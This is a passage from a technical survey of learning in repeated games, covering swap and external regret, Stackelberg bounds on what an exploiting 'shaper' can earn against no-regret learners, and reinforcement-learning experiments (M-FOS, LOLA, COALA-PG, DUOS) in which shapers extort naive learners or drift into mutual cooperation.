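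Swap regret allows a different replacement for each action the learner used. Suppose that in nine rounds of rock-paper-scissors the other player makes each move three times, and the learner happens to match it in every round. The learner earns 0 from nine ties. Playing any single move in all nine rounds would also have earned 0, so the external regret is 0. But if the learner had replaced paper with scissors, scissors with rock, and rock with paper, it would have won all nine rounds, so its swap regret is 9.

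A learning rule is "no-regret" if its external regret per round shrinks to zero as the game gets longer, whatever the other player does. It is "no-swap-regret" if the same is true of its swap regret.

Even the weaker standard rules out the worst outcomes in this literature. A player's best single action in hindsight always earns at least the player's security level, so a no-regret learner's average payoff can fall below that level by at most its regret per round. Over a long match, a shaper can still take most of the payoff above the security level but can't push the learner noticeably below it.

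### What a shaper can earn

The benchmark for the shaper is again its Stackelberg value, the best score it can get by committing to a strategy first. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) that a shaper can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner, provided the learner has no weakly dominated actions (roughly, actions that some alternative always matches or beats). The shaper slightly alters its Stackelberg strategy so that the reply it wants is strictly better for the learner than any other, then commits to the altered strategy. The share of rounds in which a no-regret learner gives any other reply then shrinks toward zero.

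Against a no-swap-regret learner, the shaper can't do better than its Stackelberg value. For each action b the learner plays, the shaper's moves in those rounds form a mixture, and b must be close to a best reply to that mixture, or the learner would have swap regret. The shaper therefore earns about what it would have earned in those rounds by committing to the mixture, which is at most its Stackelberg value.

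The cap also applies to any no-regret learner in zero-sum games and in games where the learner has only two actions. With two actions, the gain from swapping both is the sum of the gains from the two single replacements, so a learner with no external regret also has no swap regret.

With three or more actions, a shaper can earn more than its Stackelberg value. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that low swap regret is necessary as well as sufficient to prevent this. For any learning rule that lacks it, there is some game in which a shaper exceeds its Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round.

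### Beating the Stackelberg value, round by round

Deng and colleagues' example works against "mean-based" learners, which nearly always play an action whose total payoff so far is close to the highest. Multiplicative weights, probably the best-known no-regret rule, is mean-based. It plays each action with probability proportional to exp(η × the action's total payoff so far), where η is the step size. The table gives the shaper's payoff first. The 0.1 stands in for a bonus that Deng and colleagues let shrink towards zero.

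| Shaper's move | Learner plays left | Learner plays middle | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | -2, -1 | -2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, -1 | -2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The shaper does best when it plays bottom and the learner plays right. But if the shaper commits to playing bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is middle, and the shaper gets -2. If it plays bottom half the time or less, no reply gives the shaper more than 0. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

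Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner plays whichever action has the highest total so far. The shaper plays top for the first 500 rounds and bottom for the last 500.

| Rounds | Shaper | Learner | Shaper earns per round | Totals at the end (left, middle, right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50, -500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, -450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 2 | -450, 0, 0 |

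The shaper averages 0.9, and this rises towards 1 as the bonus shrinks. Middle would have been the best reply throughout the second half, but its first-half losses keep its total below right's until the end. The learner earns 0 overall, as would its best single action, so its external regret is zero. Its swap regret is 450, because middle would have earned 1 in each of the 450 rounds in which the learner played right.

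*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) points out that a profitable plan may pass through states that a fixed commitment would never reach. Lee and colleagues saw this in DUOS, whose final policy earned little without the policies that led up to it.

The learner in this example earns 0, the same as it would at the Stackelberg outcome. In the theory, a rule is manipulable if the shaper gains, whether or not the learner loses. In other games the learner does lose. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) cites auctions in which a seller facing a mean-based bidder can extract the full value of the goods, leaving the bidder with nothing.

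### Gradient steps

Mean-based learners react slowly because they weigh the whole past equally. A learner that takes gradient steps from its current strategy forgets faster, but *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) gives an example in which this does not make it safer.

Each player picks one of three actions arranged in a circle. The shaper earns 1 if their actions match. The learner earns 0 for matching, 1 for picking the next action round the circle, and 1/2 for the one after that. If the shaper commits to playing any action more than a third of the time, the learner avoids it, so the Stackelberg value is 1/3.

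The learner adjusts its three probabilities directly by gradient ascent. Once it always plays action 1, the shaper also plays action 1, and the learner shifts steadily towards action 2. During this shift, the shaper's payoff falls from 1 to 0, averaging 1/2. When the learner reaches action 2, the shaper switches to action 2 as well, and the pattern repeats through the three actions. In a simulation of 100,000 rounds, each shift from one action to the next took 633 rounds, and the shaper's payoff averaged 0.498.

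The learner averaged 0.502, almost the 0.503 that its best single action would have earned. Gradient ascent has low regret on every stretch of the game as well as overall, but Fikioris and colleagues conclude that even this stronger property doesn't prevent manipulation. The example first appeared in the group's earlier *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026), which studies a setting where a simple deterministic bidding rule is safe under a mild assumption. A rule's weakness therefore depends partly on the game.

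### Step size and the length of the match

In a zero-sum game, the Stackelberg value caps the shaper's long-run average payoff, but the shaper can earn more than that in a match of finite length. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, calculate what a shaper earns in matching pennies by alternating heads and tails against multiplicative weights with step size η. At the start of each pair of rounds, the learner's totals are level, so it plays both actions with equal probability and the shaper breaks even in expectation. In the second round, the learner favors the action that would have beaten the shaper's last move, with a gap of tanh(η) between its two probabilities, and the shaper earns that amount in expectation by switching. The shaper therefore averages tanh(η)/2 per round, or about 0.05 for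 η = 0.1 and 0.23 for η = 0.5.

If the learner updated continuously instead of in steps, this profit would disappear. Assos and colleagues proved that the shaper's total payoff in any zero-sum game would then depend only on its average strategy, so it would gain nothing by varying its play.

But reducing the step size η can also increase the exploiter's profit. In *No Coin Left Behind*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) studied a broad family of rules that includes multiplicative weights and a form of gradient descent, and found two sources of profit in zero-sum games. One grows with ηT, where T is the number of rounds, because large steps overshoot. The other grows with 1/η, because a slow learner makes poor moves for longer. The learner loses least when η is roughly proportional to 1/√T.

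The matching pennies formula from the section on changing policies has the same two parts. If a learner starts with a lean of Y₀ and takes steps of size a, the shaper's total over N episodes is at most Y₀²/(2a) + aN/2. With a starting lean of 0.5 and 100 episodes, this limit is about 0.30 per round for a step of 0.6, 0.05 for a step of 0.05 and 0.25 for a step of 0.005. The learners in the experiments probably take steps large enough that smaller ones would help them.

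### Finding the best plan

In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) found an upper bound on a shaper's payoff that holds against every no-regret learner and can be computed with a linear program. For each game, they also constructed a no-regret rule against which a shaper reaches this bound, but they designed the rule for that purpose. In some games the bound is above the Stackelberg value, but no shaper can get more than the Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner. Reaching the bound in those games requires the learner to play dominated actions, which mean-based learners hardly ever do.

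Computing the best plan against a given rule is hard in general. Assos and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best total against a learner that best-responds to the history of play. Their proof left open whether a shaper could efficiently come close enough for practical purposes. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) largely settled this question for multiplicative weights by showing that an efficient shaper must sometimes fall short by an amount proportional to the number of rounds, even when the learner's steps are tiny. *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (2026) reports that the problem stays hard in games only slightly more complex than zero-sum ones, but is easier when the learner has two actions.

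These results offer a learner little protection in small games, because they concern the best plan in the worst case, and a shaper needs only a good plan for the game it is playing. M-FOS and Shaper found such plans by trial and error.

### From single moves to memory-one policies

Two ways of applying the theory to the repeated prisoner's dilemma lead to opposite advice. One treats each round as a separate game with two actions. Cooperating then earns the learner exactly 1 less per round than defecting, because external regret holds the other player's moves fixed. A no-regret learner must therefore almost stop cooperating, and the Stackelberg value is -2. By this standard, two tit-for-tat players who each earn -1 per round also each have a regret of 1 per round, although either of them would soon lose by defecting.

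Policy regret avoids this mistake by accounting for how the other player would have responded, but it is much harder to keep low. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) proves that for every learner there is an adaptive opponent and a game in which policy regret grows in proportion to the length of play.

The other approach treats a whole memory-one policy as one action and an inner episode as one round. The table compares the Stackelberg values under both approaches with some scores from earlier sections.

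| Game | Stackelberg value, single moves | Stackelberg value, memory-one policies | A shaper's score against a naive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | -2 | about -0.5 | -0.1 (Shaper) |
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0 | 0.9 (Shaper) |
| Chicken | 1 | 1 | 0.97 (M-FOS) |

A learner with no swap regret over memory-one policies would limit Shaper's payoff to about -0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma. That limit still allows a fixed extortion policy to take nearly everything above the learner's security level. In chicken, the limit is 1, which is the highest payoff in the game, so it doesn't constrain Shaper at all. The limit removes all of the shaper's long-run profit only in matching pennies, where the remaining short-run profit depends on the learner's rule, its step size and the length of the match.

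Naive learners don't have this protection anyway. The learner that scored -2.8 against Shaper had a regret of at least 0.8 per round. Part of the reason is that the usual guarantees for gradient ascent require a payoff that is linear, or at least concave, in the learner's strategy. A one-shot game meets this condition, but a memory-one policy doesn't, because the effects of its five probabilities multiply from round to round. The flat ends of the logistic function add to the problem. The guarantees also require small steps and many rounds, but Lu and colleagues' learner used a large step size and made only 100 updates.

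It isn't obvious how to define swap regret in games with more structure than a payoff table. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) gives three definitions of increasing strength. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that ordinary no-swap-regret isn't enough to prevent manipulation in extensive-form games, where players move in sequence and can react to earlier moves.

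### Protections and their costs

A no-swap-regret rule gives the most thorough protection. Fikioris and colleagues' version forecasts the payoff of each action and plays the best reply to the forecast. It tracks forecast errors separately for each reply it makes, because errors that cancel overall can still be exploitable. In matching pennies, for example, the forecasts of a learner trying to match the shaper could favour heads whenever the shaper plays tails, and tails whenever the shaper plays heads. The forecasts would be right on average, but the learner would lose every round.

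Using such a rule requires knowing what every action would have earned, and Fikioris and colleagues' error bound grows at least in proportion to the number of actions. Allowing ten levels for each of the five probabilities in a memory-one policy gives 100,000 actions, so the guarantee is not useful for a match of 100 updates. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* also warns that the protection can take a very long time to develop.

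No-swap-regret learning can also lower a learner's payoff. Brown and colleagues showed that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium (one in which neither player randomises), at least one of two no-swap-regret learners would earn more by committing to its Stackelberg strategy. Zero-sum games such as matching pennies are an exception. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue in favour of no-swap-regret rules. They compare rules for a learner that doesn't know what its opponent wants, and call one rule dominated if another does at least as well against every possible opponent and strictly better against some. No-swap-regret rules are never dominated, whereas multiplicative weights is dominated in some games. But many other rules are undominated too, and in some contract problems both sides do better when the learner uses a manipulable rule.

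A learner can protect itself more easily by randomising its moves. If its moves are fully predictable, it can lose every round of matching pennies, as the language-model learner nearly did. In chicken, however, two drivers who randomise will sometimes crash.

A learner can also hide its preferences. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) shows that a shaper that doesn't know the learner's payoffs may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the precision it wants. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers a learner that sets a limit on its regret and, within that limit, sometimes plays worse replies to make its payoffs harder to infer. This gains the learner nothing if the shaper already knows the game. Fast adaptation makes concealment harder. Brown and colleagues found that a shaper can discover its Stackelberg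 strategy far sooner against gradient descent than against some mean-based rules, because a forgetful learner quickly reveals its best reply to anything the shaper tries.

Finally, a learner can keep its ordinary rule but switch to a safe action when its payoffs are poor. Brown and colleagues use a similar device in their proofs, where each player follows an agreed schedule and switches permanently to a no-regret rule if the other deviates too often. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner could defect for good once its average payoff fell clearly below -2. This would have prevented most of the losses to Shaper. It wouldn't stop an extortioner that leaves the learner at -1.9, and a false alarm early in a match with LOLA would prevent the learner from earning the -1.54 it could have had by continuing to learn.

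## Training partners and look-ahead: when extortion turns into cooperation

A shaper's behaviour depends on both the learner's rule and the partners the shaper trained with. M-FOS and Shaper usually train only on naive learners. Lee and colleagues paired agents trained this way with each other in three games. In their prisoner's dilemma, players get 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. They get 0 for a crash in chicken and 4 each for the best outcome in the stag hunt.

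| Game | M-FOS against a naive learner | Shaper against a naive learner | M-FOS against Shaper | Shaper against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.88 | 3.53 | 1.42 | 1.35 |
| Chicken | 3.91 | 3.92 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Stag hunt | 3.93 | 3.82 | 3.97 | 3.97 |

Two agents that do very well against naive learners mostly defect or crash when they play each other. They avoid this in the stag hunt, where both players want the same outcome.

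Selfish shapers can learn to cooperate if they keep training after they meet. Meulemans and colleagues got this result without the changed payoff that the language-model shaper needed.

### Two extortioners training on each other

The clearest version of the experiment uses the exact prisoner's dilemma, in which each policy consists of five probabilities and nothing is sampled. Shapers first trained against naive learners and learned to extort them. Meulemans and colleagues then trained two of these shapers against each other, and their extortion policies became cooperative. The same happened when a shaper trained against copies of itself.

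The objective was always the total return over a meta-episode. A naive learner updates after every inner episode, so a shaper can influence what it does later. Another shaper of this kind keeps one policy for the whole meta-episode, so the first shaper can't change that policy along the way. The shaping gradient then reduces to the plain gradient that a naive learner follows. An extortioner that meets another extortioner therefore learns exactly as its victims do, and against extortion the plain gradient points towards cooperation.

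The small model from the first section can show how this plays out. Let both players cooperate with probability r after the other cooperates and d after the other defects. Without discounting, the slopes of one player's payoff are

in its own r: k · c · [2(r′ - d′) - 1]

in its own d: k · (1 - c) · [2(r′ - d′) - 1]

where r′ and d′ are the partner's probabilities, c is the fraction of rounds in which the partner cooperates, and k is a positive number. The bracket is the same one that decided whether a naive learner cooperates.

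Two extortioners with d = 0 both earn -2 at first, because each returns only part of the other's cooperation and cooperation falls to zero. But while r′ - d′ is above one half, each gains by cooperating more. The table shows where they end up if both take small, equal steps directly on their probabilities.

| Extortion factor at the start | r at the start | r at the end | d at the end | Each earns at the end |
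|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.20 | -1 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.29 | -1 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | -1 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.12 | -1.76 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.04 | -1.92 |

Mild extortioners become a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, but those with a starting factor above about 4.6 get stuck. While the partner rarely cooperates, d rises faster than r, and for these harsher extortioners the gap between d and r shrinks to one half before cooperation takes hold. At that point neither player gains by changing.

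The exact cut-off is specific to this model, which has no discounting and leaves out each player's own last move. Still, the existence of a cut-off suggests that mutual extortion doesn't lead to cooperation from every starting point, and some of the later experiments did get stuck or collapse.

### Why the pool needs naive learners

Meulemans and colleagues also trained shapers from scratch in a mixed pool. Each update was a weighted average of two gradients, one from play against naive learners and one from play against another shaper. The shapers learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the naive learners, the shapers stayed in mutual defection.

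With these simple policies, it is unsurprising that shapers fail to cooperate when there are no naive learners in training. Two shapers that only meet each other follow plain gradients, so they in effect become naive learners and defect, as two naive learners would.

In the mixed pool, the gradient from playing naive learners lowers d, because a shaper that forgives defection weakens the learner's reason to cooperate. It also lowers r whenever r is higher than needed to keep the learner cooperating. The gradient from playing another extortioner raises both d and r. In the small model, this combination should also help harsh extortioners that would otherwise get stuck, since the naive learners keep d low while the other shapers raise r.

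Mutual defection is an equilibrium of the ordinary repeated game but not of the mixed pool, where a constant defector gains by rewarding learners that cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues started shapers at about 1% cooperation. The shapers quickly learned to shape naive learners but kept defecting against each other for a while, because shaping gave them no reason to cooperate in the first round. Once both shapers reciprocated, opening with cooperation began to benefit them, and they shifted fairly suddenly to mutual cooperation.

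In the small model, suppose two extortioners with a factor of 3 are stuck in defection and one of them cooperates once. The other cooperates in return with probability 5/7, the first player responds to that with probability 5/7, and so on. Over the whole exchange, the player that made the opening move gains 0.875 on average and its partner gains 2.625.

Tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium of the mixed pool either. Shapers that started from it moved to a policy that got naive learners to cooperate faster in a test of 20 learner updates, and the shapers still cooperated fully with each other. The small model can't reproduce this, because tit-for-tat already has the largest possible difference between r and d. The faster policy probably also uses the shaper's own last move.

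### M-FOS moves gradually to self-play

Lu and colleagues found a training schedule that fits this analysis before the analysis existed. An M-FOS agent starts by playing only naive learners. The probability of facing a naive learner then falls slowly to zero, as another M-FOS agent increasingly takes its place. Two agents trained this way averaged -1.01 in the prisoner's dilemma, and their final policies were mostly close to tit-for-tat.

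Lee and colleagues reproduced the result with their own payoffs. Two M-FOS agents trained on this schedule scored 2.988 each, where full cooperation gives 3. M-FOS agents trained only on naive learners scored close to the worst of the agents compared when they played copies of themselves. The original code cuts the probability of a naive partner by 0.0015 per update, so it reaches zero at update 667 of 1,024. Cooperation lasted more than 350 updates without any naive learners, which suggests that shapers need naive learners to reach cooperation but not to keep it.

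The schedule is less reliable in the Coin Game. Lu and colleagues reported a score of 20.56 for each agent. Three reruns with their code gave 8.74, 14.44 and 22.42, and only the last met Lee and colleagues' standard for a successful reproduction. In a version of the game with slightly different rules, two runs scored above 25 and one scored -3.48.

The M-FOS scores of -1.01 against a copy and -0.51 against a naive learner also come from separate training runs. By the end of the schedule, an agent no longer met naive learners, and Lu and colleagues didn't test whether it would still exploit one. M-FOS can learn to cooperate and to extort, but these scores don't show a single agent doing both.

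### LOLA with a longer look-ahead

Two LOLA agents reach cooperation without any naive learners in the pool, which was hard to explain on this account. Meulemans and colleagues point out that each LOLA agent plays against a simulated naive learner, which starts from the other agent's current policy and takes one or more naive gradient steps.

After one or two look-ahead steps, the simulated learner still behaves much like the real partner, which is also trying to extort. The LOLA update therefore reflects both a learner it can influence and a partner that resists. After 20 steps, the simulated learner is far from the partner's actual policy, and only the incentive to extort remains.

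In experiments with exact gradients, two LOLA agents learned to cooperate when they used few look-ahead steps, but their payoffs fell as the number of steps rose towards 20. To find out why, Meulemans and colleagues froze a policy from the 20-step runs and trained a new naive learner against it. The policy extorted the learner into unequal cooperation, which a policy that always defects couldn't have done. The two LOLA agents had scored badly because each was trying to extort the other.

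In the earlier calculation, a higher look-ahead rate made LOLA more generous because the single long step overshot. When the look-ahead is instead a series of shorter steps, the simulated learner can reach full cooperation and stop there, so the shaper has no reason to offer anything extra.

Adding the plain gradient back fixed the 20-step version. The plain gradient responds to the partner as it is now, so it restores the pressure that the long look-ahead removes. The researchers mixed in more of the plain gradient for longer look-aheads.

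| Look-ahead steps | Weight on the LOLA gradient | Weight on the plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Looking further ahead helps an agent against a naive learner but hurts it against another agent that does the same. A better model of how naive learners change doesn't help a shaper whose partner is not a naive learner.

### COALA-PG: shaping a learner that averages over many games

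Outside the exact game, a naive learner estimates its gradient from a batch of B games played in parallel. This creates a problem for the shaper because a single cooperative move in one game shifts the learner's next update by only about 1/B, but the updated learner then plays in all B games.

Meulemans and colleagues designed COALA-PG to take this into account. It gives each action the weight

(1/B) · (rest of the current episode's return in the same game) + (1/B) · (return from all later episodes, added up over all B games)

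and then sums over all actions in all games. The update rule in M-FOS's public code is nearly the same, but it lacks the 1/B in front of the current episode's return. It therefore counts immediate reward B times too heavily.

Suppose B is 16, and cooperating costs the shaper 1 point now but raises its later return by 0.1 in each of the 16 games. The true gain is 1.6 for a cost of 1. COALA-PG compares a cost of 1/16, or about 0.06, with a gain of 0.1, and favours cooperating. The M-FOS rule compares a cost of 1 with the same 0.1 and favours defecting. (The COALA-PG paper at one point describes the M-FOS bias the other way round, but its formulas and its measurements of the gradients agree with this account.)

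The problem didn't affect M-FOS's own results in the prisoner's dilemma, because those used exact returns.

For the sampled prisoner's dilemma, Meulemans and colleagues used a recurrent network whose memory spans the whole meta-episode, which consists of 20 inner episodes of 10 rounds each. Trained only on naive learners, the COALA-PG shaper rarely defected early in the meta-episode and exploited the learner towards the end. This timing makes sense because a learner can't respond to anything after its last update. A shaper with the same network but the M-FOS rule defected from the start and earned less.

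The researchers then trained four shapers in a pool where 75% of partners were naive learners. The shapers weren't told which kind of partner they had and had to infer it from play. The COALA-PG shapers cooperated with each other and, according to the researchers, still extorted the naive learners. Shapers trained with the M-FOS rule ended up defecting, as did COALA-PG shapers in a pool without naive learners.

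A sampled version of LOLA also learned to cooperate in this setting, although it learned to defect in tests by Kim and colleagues. In another run, a COALA-PG shaper trained with an M-FOS-rule shaper and naive learners. Both shapers earned about -1.15 on the main scale, so each cooperated in roughly 85% of rounds. By contrast, M-FOS-rule shapers defect when they train only with each other and naive learners.

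The one attempt to repeat the mixed-pool result failed. Lee and colleagues had to rebuild COALA-PG without the original code. Their version passed a test of shaping naive learners, scoring about 1.4 where they required at least 0.4. But in the mixed pool it scored 0.035 on a measure where they required at least 0.5, and it also failed with the original number of optimiser steps. This doesn't refute the original finding, since a rebuilt method can fail for reasons unrelated to the idea, but it leaves the evidence for cooperation in mixed pools stronger in the exact game than in the sampled one.

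The rebuilt shaper's extortion didn't carry over well to the tournament either. The matches were longer than in training and the naive learner was different, and the shaper earned 2.02 to the learner's 1.93.

### Adapting within a single game

The experiments so far separate learners, which update often, from shapers, which update rarely. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removes this division. Its agents are recurrent networks that play one 100-round game and remember all of it. A trained network can work out its partner's policy during the game and adjust its moves without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning.

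Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against players with fixed, randomly drawn memory-one policies. The agents learned to cooperate with each other under both A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and PPI. PPI trains a network to predict how the game will continue, uses it to simulate the next 15 rounds, and shifts probability towards the moves that do better.

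To study the steps of this process separately, Weis and colleagues then trained an agent only on the fixed players until it could find a good reply to each one within a game, and froze its weights. A new agent trained against the frozen one learned to extort it by exploiting how it adapts during play. On the main scale, the new agent earned about -1.1 with PPI and about -0.75 with A2C. Both scores are below the -0.5 ceiling, so they don't show that the frozen agent fell below its security level.

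When two PPI extortioners trained on each other, they moved to cooperation, as in the exact game. Two A2C extortioners also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later fell back into mutual defection.

In-context learning thus makes an agent both a naive learner within a game, because it adapts to whatever its partner does, and a shaper over the course of training. The result is relevant to language models, which also adapt in context, although the networks studied were small and played only the prisoner's dilemma.

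Removing the fixed players led to mutual defection. So did telling each agent at the start of the game whether it faced another learning agent or a fixed player and, if the player was fixed, what its policy was. An agent with this information does not need to learn about its partner through play. It can also use one policy for fixed players and another for learning agents, so the learning agents play each other as if the fixed players had been removed. Cooperation here seems to depend on the agents not knowing at first who they are playing.

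### What the naive learners get

These shapers cooperate with their peers, but not out of concern for their partner's payoff, so there is no reason to expect them to cooperate with naive learners. Lee and colleagues used the shaper DUOS to hold a naive learner to 0.90 per round. DUOS earned 2.93 per round when paired with a copy of itself, and both copies cooperated in 99.8% of rounds by the end of such a match.

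DUOS shows that one agent can cooperate almost fully with copies of itself and still hold a naive learner below its security level. It isn't a clean example of extortion turning into cooperation, because the researchers credited both players with their average payoff during training against copies, which rewards cooperation directly.

The shapers in the exact game are a partial exception. Their policies respond only to the previous round, so they can't distinguish a naive learner from another shaper. If such a policy cooperates fully with a copy of itself, it almost always cooperates after mutual cooperation. A naive learner that has settled into cooperation with it therefore gets about -1 per round, the same as another shaper would. The learner is safe only because the shaper lacks the information to treat it differently. COALA-PG's recurrent network can identify its partner over many episodes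 and adapt its play to that partner.

Any lasting cooperation also seems to depend on the shapers having trained with similar partners. DUOS cooperated with versions of itself from other training runs, and it did fairly well with LOLA, earning 2.58 to LOLA's 2.76. It earned 2.53 against Reciprocator, but only 1.28 to 1.93 against the other five shapers in the tournament, including M-FOS and Shaper.

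Being a shaper doesn't fully protect an agent from extortion either, because which agent counts as naive depends on which one learns faster. A LOLA agent updates as often as a naive learner does. Meulemans and colleagues expect that a COALA-PG shaper, which can watch many LOLA agents learn from start to finish, would extort them too. They didn't run this match, which they considered unfair to LOLA. However, M-FOS had already reduced LOLA's score to -2.09 in one of its training set-ups.

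Under the formula for two extortioners, a shaper gains by cooperating more only if its partner's r′ - d′ is above one half. A naive learner that cooperates 95% of the time regardless of what the shaper does has a difference of zero, so the shaper's immediate incentive is to defect against it. The shaper has a reason to hold back only while the learner might still change. To get the terms that shapers give each other, the learner would have to cooperate less after the shaper defects, and keep doing so even when its own gradient points the other way.
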